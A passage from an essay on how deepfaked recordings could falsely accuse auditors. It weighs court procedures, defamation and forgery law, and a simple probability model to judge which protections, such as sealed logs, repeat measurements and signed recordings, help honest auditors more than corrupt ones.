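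The delay may do limited harm. Pfefferkorn reported in August 2025 that attempts to submit deepfakes as evidence seemed rare and easy to expose, and that defendants who falsely called genuine videos fake had failed in several courts. But the known cases exclude any forgery that fooled a judge. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe a California judge who noticed that a witness's face in a video barely moved. They point out that an inexpensive subscription can now produce a far better fake. They also report that a woman in Florida spent two days in jail over text messages that her former boyfriend had allegedly fabricated, and that prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges.

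*Deepfakes in Court* proposes that judges hold a hearing on disputed material long before the trial, and exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) consider forgeries that no test can detect, and argue that courts can handle them as they already handle lying witnesses, by examining the context and letting each side challenge the other's evidence. This requires time and somebody to cross-examine, and the hospital has neither when an anonymous post appears a week before the signing.

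Punishing forgers is harder than excluding their work. Diamantis and colleagues explain that the First Amendment's protection of speech limits laws aimed specifically at deepfakes, though general laws already cover many harmful uses. Defamation law would apply to a forged confession. Public figures must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, but they should be able to prove this against the forger. They have to find the forger first, though, and a person who shared the recording in good faith may not be liable. Criminal forgery laws generally concern false documents made with intent to defraud, so they fit a fake invoice better than a cloned voice. Dazhon Darien's conviction over the Pikesville recording was for disrupting school operations.

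### Protections that a corrupt auditor could use

The main objection to all these measures is that they can protect corrupt auditors from true accusations as well as honest auditors from false ones. A corrupt director can warn clients about deepfakes, sue a whistleblower for defamation, or point to a clean disclosure page.

The objection is right about some of the measures, and the earlier model helps identify which. If the false-accusation rate is 20%, then out of 10,000 auditors, 1,900 honest ones and 260 corrupt ones face a recording. Suppose investigators dismiss 80% of forged recordings and 20% of genuine ones. They would clear 1,520 honest auditors and about 86 corrupt ones. Of the 554 auditors still under suspicion, 31% would be corrupt, compared with 12% before the investigation. If the investigators instead dismissed genuine recordings as often as forged ones, the figure would be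 13%, and the hospital would have learned almost nothing from the investigation.

A protection is worth having if innocent auditors can use it more successfully than guilty ones. Sealed logs pass this test for charges of tampering, because an auditor that rewrote its records after the audit can't produce a file that matches the hash. Repeat measurements like those used in Gujarat also pass, because they catch corrupt auditors without waiting for an accusation. General warnings do worse because they make viewers doubt genuine confessions as well as fake ones. The threat of a lawsuit also does worse if it silences a truthful employee more easily than an anonymous forger, as it may.

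If an investigating body accepted only signed recordings, it would reject most forgeries, but also genuine evidence such as a nurse's phone photo of a bribe. Brundage and colleagues support protected channels for whistleblowers and argue that when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification, its auditors should draw adverse conclusions. The same could apply to an accused auditor that has published hashes of its logs but won't let an investigator see the files.

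The hospital could follow the order of proof in draft Rule 901(c). The accused auditor would first have to offer some evidence that the recording is fake, such as proof that the director was abroad on the day it was supposedly made. A denial alone would not be enough. The accuser would then have to show that the recording is probably genuine. Some honest auditors would have no such evidence, particularly if the recording gave no date or place, so the hospital would still need a second auditor ready to repeat the test.
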